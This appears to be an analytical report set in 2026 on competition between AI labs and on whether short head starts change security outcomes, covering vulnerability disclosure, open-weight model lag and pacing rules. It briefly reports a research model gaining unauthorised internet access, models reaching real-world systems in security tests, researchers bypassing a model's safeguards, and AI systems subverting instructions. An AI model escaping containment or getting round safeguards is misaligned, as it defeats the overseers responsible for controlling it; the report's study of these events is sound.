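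This was enough to stop Anthropic pulling further ahead in relative terms. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter. In the third it grew 47 percent, about as fast as OpenAI's, so it remained about 1.7 times OpenAI's. The gap in dollars widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

Price was part of the reason. Forlini cites a report that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after the company cut its prices several times. Anthropic also lowered its prices, and told investors that reductions and discounts had taken about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. An engineer can switch models in an afternoon, whereas a typist in the 1890s would have had to retrain, so Anthropic's lead in coding may be easier to lose than its size suggests.

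OpenAI's recovery then slowed too. Its yearly revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, writes that the products OpenAI showed developers that autumn looked like catch-up. A good part of Anthropic's lead thus survived the first eight months of a determined response by a rival with more users, although that is a short test.

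### A better market or a faster laboratory

Coding could have helped Anthropic by making money, by speeding up its research, or both. If it only made money, choosing it early mattered as choosing a good market does in any business. But if coding tools made the next model arrive sooner, that choice also changed the pace of AI progress, and a company that chose well would pull further ahead with each new model.

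Coding was arguably the better market. The Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told Tech Brew that business customers bring larger and more predictable revenue, and that buyers of coding tools can see more clearly what they get for their money. OpenAI's own accounts support this. By August it was earning more from businesses than from consumers, so consumers brought in less than $5 billion of its third-quarter revenue. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is at most about $4 per user for the quarter.

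That may change, since OpenAI has begun selling advertising and says it has signed up 100,000 advertisers. Investors who spoke to Forlini thought OpenAI's consumer brand could eventually bring higher profit margins. An early lead in users can last for years before its value becomes clear.

The evidence that coding sped up Anthropic's research is more indirect. METR thinks AI assistance is the main cause of the company's recent acceleration, and models trained to write software for customers can also write it for the company's researchers. The acceleration began in late 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was still about $2 billion, so money from coding customers can't have started it. However, investors who expected that money may have paid for some of the chips.

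A company can use coding tools without selling them, and OpenAI's researchers use coding agents too. If selling coding tools gave Anthropic a large extra advantage in research, its models should by now be pulling away from OpenAI's. The results from November show no public sign of this. Anthropic may have been behind and used the extra speed to catch up, which would fit its slow progress on the Epoch index before late 2025. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether that happened or Anthropic simply made good products and hired well.

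Revenue probably matters more to research now than it did then. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and needs customers to pay for it. The company that sells the most may therefore be able to run the most experiments. If labour cannot speed up research much without more experiments, a commercial lead would help research even if the product had nothing to do with AI development.

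### How long the best model stays the best

Leads in model quality have been much shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the 169 scored by the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equaled about four months of progress. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Anthropic had held a clear public lead for eight days at most.

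OpenAI must have been working on its model long before Fable 5.2 came out, since it could not have done four months of research in eight days. The two companies may have been level for most of that time. Public rankings depend on launch dates as well as on research. As an extreme example, Anthropic may have had the best chatbot in the world in the summer of 2022 but had no public lead.

Launch dates alone can create apparent leads. Suppose two equally good laboratories each improve by 14 points a year and release a model every four months, with their launches two months apart. Each new model beats the rival's latest by 2.3 points and leads for two months, so first place alternates between the laboratories even though neither is ahead. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was about twice that gap, which suggests a real advance over the older model, but not necessarily over anything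 OpenAI had not yet released.

The same thing happens across the industry. Rijo reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and that it topped a different index of AI models. Within three weeks, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each led or shared the lead on some respected measure. Evans calls frontier models commodities, meaning customers can replace one with another, and thinks OpenAI's side projects were attempts to find something more durable to sell.

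Evans adds that a commodity can still be extremely hard to make. He compares AI with chip manufacturing, where fewer companies remained at the leading edge with each generation. Meta fell behind and spent billions on hiring to try to catch up, and Microsoft and Amazon have not managed to join the leaders with models of their own. A leading company may therefore stay ahead of companies outside the leading group for a long time, even though its lead over the others in that group is brief.

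### The followers and their lag

Many of those followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Once an open-weight model matches a capability, nobody can control who gets it, so companies that keep a model to themselves can control access to its capabilities only until open-weight models catch up.

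The table converts a lag into points on the Epoch index. The first column of figures uses the pace of about 14 points a year. The other columns show how many points the same lag would equal if progress were 2 or 13 times as fast.

| Lag behind the leader | At 14 points a year | Twice as fast | Thirteen times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 7 points | 46 points |
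| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 91 points |

An eight-day delay hardly matters at the old pace, but at 13 times that pace it means falling behind by nearly the whole difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

The table holds each lag constant in calendar time, but lags may change. Suppose an open-weight developer is six months, or seven points, behind the leader, and only the leader doubles its pace. After a year the leader has gained 28 points and the follower 14, so the gap has tripled to 21 points and the lag has grown to nine months. If the follower also doubles its pace, the gap stays at seven points and the lag shrinks to three months.

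Whether an early lead lasts depends on who can use the best AI for research. A laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own staff can speed up its research before its competitors do. But followers know what is possible, and they can learn from published methods and the leaders' products. In November, at least, OpenAI was close to Anthropic, so any private speedup had not produced a lasting public gap. A company with far fewer chips might find it much harder to keep up.

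### Which leads lasted

The length of a head start is a poor guide to how long the lead lasts. OpenAI had a head start of years over Anthropic in coding and in sales to businesses, but lost its revenue lead within about a year after a better product came out. ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers for nearly four years, though its head start over Claude was only three or four months. Anthropic's revenue lead began only in the first half of 2026 and could prove either brief or lasting. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

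Familiarity seems to explain lasting leads better than timing. ChatGPT was the first assistant most people tried, and they had little reason to compare it with others as long as it kept improving. Businesses compare products more carefully, especially when each query costs money. A charity that gets a safety tool into hospitals early might therefore keep its users if it can upgrade the tool as models improve. If it relies on having the best model, others will probably match it within months, or even days.

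These are only a few cases, and they are famous because the products or companies became large. We could learn at least as much about going first from an assistant that launched before ChatGPT and failed, but hardly anyone remembers one. The same three or four companies also appear in every comparison, so one firm's good management can look like a general rule.

Most of ChatGPT's lead also formed before AI progress sped up. People took nearly four years to build the habits that now keep them using it, and its models changed many times during that period. If models improved 13 times as fast, the gap between a familiar assistant and a newer one could become too large to ignore within weeks. A company that fell behind even briefly might then lose users who would once have waited for its next release.

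## Do weeks of head start or delay change safety outcomes?

A lead of a few months may be too short to win a market but long enough to repair software before attackers get equally good AI. In 2026, AI companies and governments made several decisions that gained or lost weeks for safety. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but for some of these decisions there are good records of what people did with the time.

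### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders access to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, before anyone else. Anthropic (2026) said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under Project Glasswing, the company kept the model off general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

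Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by May 22. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model's help two versions earlier. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

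How long the head start lasted depends on whom the defenders were racing. OpenAI came close to catching up almost immediately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had ready the same month, completed it in three.

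Anthropic's ordinary customers waited nine weeks, until the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has strong safeguards against misuse. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It evidently ended the exclusive period when it judged the safeguards ready, without waiting for maintainers to fix the flaws.

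Attackers who wanted a model they could run without safeguards waited about seven months. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the first open-weight model at that level. Anthropic had predicted in early June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight one appeared about five months later.

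AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). But models were also improving faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February its estimate was every 4.7 months. Tasks become 1.7 to 2.4 times as long in six to ten months at the slower rate, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in four to seven months at the faster rate. Defenders therefore had less time to prepare for at least as large a jump, though the two doubling-time estimates use overlapping data.

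### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count of the results. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current version of that page (Anthropic, 2026).

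| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports.

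These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some are false alarms, and many of the flaws are minor. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches as the usual 90-day disclosure deadline approached. That deadline passed in August for everything in the May column. Even if all 629 patches were for that first batch, about three fifths of it would still have no known patch.

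The security researcher Bruce Schneier was already suspicious of the figures in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that outsiders had to take the company's word for the data. The patched share has since risen from 6 to 12 percent, but that does not resolve his complaints.

Flaws queue for review as well as for patching. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 17 percent of them. Of those, 94 percent were real. Anthropic says this human review is what limits the number of reports. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. A better model would lengthen both queues unless it also took over some of the reviewing and patching. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview for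 that work.

Other people can find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. The security company VulnCheck found 18 cases in which somebody had already fixed a flaw when Anthropic reported it. The other finders in these cases evidently wanted the flaws fixed, whereas an attacker would not have told the maintainer.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, which they can do without waiting for volunteers or going through a disclosure process. The comparison is rough because the flaws may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that a head start helps defenders much more when they can act on a report the same day.

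Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably leaves out flaws nobody has patched yet. By convention, whoever found the flaw then waits about 45 more days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the patch. On that schedule of about 59 days, a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day of Glasswing could be safely closed four days before Fable 5 came out. Flaws reported as late as the start of September could be closed before the open-weight model arrived in November.

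If AI progress, including that of the open-weight developers, were 13 times as fast, the seven-month lead would shrink to about 16 days. Maintainers could write an average patch in that time, and users would have two days to install it. Much of Glasswing's benefit so far therefore depended on AI progress being slow enough for people to use the lead. At the faster pace, the same plan would work only if maintainers and users had already cut those 59 days to about two weeks.

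### What attackers did with AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) watched for attacks throughout this period. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

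Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. As of November 3, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses, which is how the agency described the attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers were working faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking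 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

This is some evidence against the idea that a few weeks' difference at the frontier decides who is safe. The rise began in September, two months before anyone could download a model as good as Mythos 5. The best open-weight model of the summer, Kimi K3, was far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on about 20. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which AISI and CAISI took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks.

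Cheap models may have mattered more than excellent ones. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models from around the turn of the year and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. An attacker looking for any organisation that has neglected its updates may well do better with seventy attempts using a mediocre model than with one using a good model.

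A hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches gains nothing from Apple's early access to Mythos Preview and would benefit more from a week spent on updates. Glasswing may still have helped well-defended targets, since the flaws in Firefox and Linux are the sort that could have enabled attacks on them. The lack of such attacks so far could mean that the head start worked or that attackers found easier ways in. The coming months will give better evidence, because an open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 is now available and thousands of reported flaws have no known patch.

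Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that newer frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have meanwhile beaten the hardest simulation AISI has built. Defenders who can use these models have a new lead over people who rely on open models, but they still have the same backlog of patches to work through.

### A weakness found before anyone depended on it

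Finding a flaw early avoids the patching problem when nobody is using the system yet. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, Mythos Preview and one researcher found a weakness that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

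HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could do so because no bank, browser or government had deployed it. If HAWK had become a standard and a million devices had adopted it every month, each month's delay in finding the weakness would have added a million devices to replace.

RSA, an encryption method in use since the 1970s, is in that harder position. In September an Anthropic engineer, Stephen Weis, used Claude to break an 896-bit RSA challenge number, a record. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Specialists have recommended longer keys for years, but anyone who still has short ones in old equipment must find and replace them one by one, which will be slow in whatever order announcements are made.

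The HAWK case is good evidence that a few weeks can matter a lot just before an institution makes a commitment. It is less clear how much AI improved the outcome. Human experts might have caught the weakness before the standard was final, since that is the purpose of a review, but they had already had two years and hadn't found it.

By December the question was whether to search for cryptographic weaknesses at all. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also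 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories.

She distinguishes delaying publication from delaying research. If publication is delayed, users have time to change their systems while few people know about the weakness. They don't get that time from a delay in research, because they don't yet know what to change, and any rival who continues gets the head start instead. The 18 flaws that others fixed first suggest that independent discovery is common for ordinary software bugs. It is probably rarer for a weakness like HAWK's, which took an expert and $100,000 to find. Still, if open-weight models trail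 the best closed ones by four to seven months, a weakness that an AI model discovered may not stay secret much longer than that, and replacing a cryptographic standard usually takes years.

The HAWK case also suggests an order of work: laboratories should examine systems that institutions are about to deploy before systems already in use.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI twice stopped part of its work in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means.

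*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what OpenAI has changed since. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has not published which of these changes it finished during the 11 days, or which it could have made without stopping. The pause did at least keep the same fault from recurring while engineers worked on it.

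The pause seems to have done OpenAI little commercial harm, since the company roughly matched Fable 5.2 within eight days of its release. If the pause delayed OpenAI's model by the full 11 days, OpenAI could otherwise have launched about three days before Fable 5.2.

The table converts the year's delays and head starts into progress at the older pace.

| Decision | Length | If progress is twice as fast | If progress is 13 times as fast |
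|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days | 22 days | nearly 5 months |
| OpenAI's first pause | 14 days | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 days | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| US government access before release | up to 30 days | up to 2 months | up to 13 months |
| Glasswing before Fable 5 | 63 days | 4 months | over 2 years |

These figures measure how much progress a company gives up by pausing. How much safety work it gets done during the pause depends on whether AI speeds up that work too.

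### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government imposed a different kind of delay. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the shutdown unprecedented.

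Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

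The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. Mythos 5 was available only to trusted Glasswing partners, who lost it for two weeks. On June 26 the government restored access for a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers, according to the company's statement quoted in Fortune (2026). Foreign partners waited longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls on Fable 5 four days after the June 26 decision, as reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

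If Anthropic's account is right, the order improved safety very little, because attackers could get the same help from models that remained available. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter contained no details. CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

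The order may have achieved more through what Anthropic promised afterwards. The company offered the government earlier access to new models, set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious bypasses, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale could save weeks in the next dispute because officials and companies would not have to first argue about how bad a bypass is.

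### Should rules count days or capability?

A June executive order proposed a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. There is little public evidence of what this has achieved, and by early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Early testing doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards.

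A 30-day wait for government examination is modest while open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones. If everyone's progress were 13 times as fast, that lag would be 9 to 16 days. An open-weight model could then match a new closed model before the government had finished examining it, unless the open-weight developers needed to learn from the released closed model. In that case, defenders would have spent the wait without the better model.

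In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Because this rule is based on capability, it adjusts to the pace of progress, and laboratories reach the next limit sooner when progress is faster.

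Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to cooperate. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

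Any single measure of general ability may also miss a jump in one dangerous field, such as cybersecurity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking many indicators, such as how companies divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. It suggests that companies report the sensitive ones confidentially. It also warns that fast progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

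A rule can use capability to trigger reviews and calendar time to set their length. For example, developers might have to stop for a 30-day review after every 7-point gain on the Epoch index, a gain that took six months at the old rate of 14 points a year.

| Speed-up factor between reviews | Time to gain 7 points | Time including the review | Resulting pace, compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
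| 1 | 6 months | 7 months | 0.9 times |
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 13 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 times |

Under this rule, progress could never exceed about six times the old pace, however good AI became at research, because each 7 points of progress would take at least 30 days, the length of the review. Reviewers would also never face a jump of more than 7 points. If the only rule were a 30-day review before each release, a company that progressed at 13 times the old pace and released a model every four months would give reviewers a jump of about 60 points each time.

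The limit on pace works only if development stops during the review. A rule that covers only public release lets a company keep training and use the unreleased model to build the next one. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review matters more if AI systems are doing the research, because the staff may have finished the next model before the public sees the current one.
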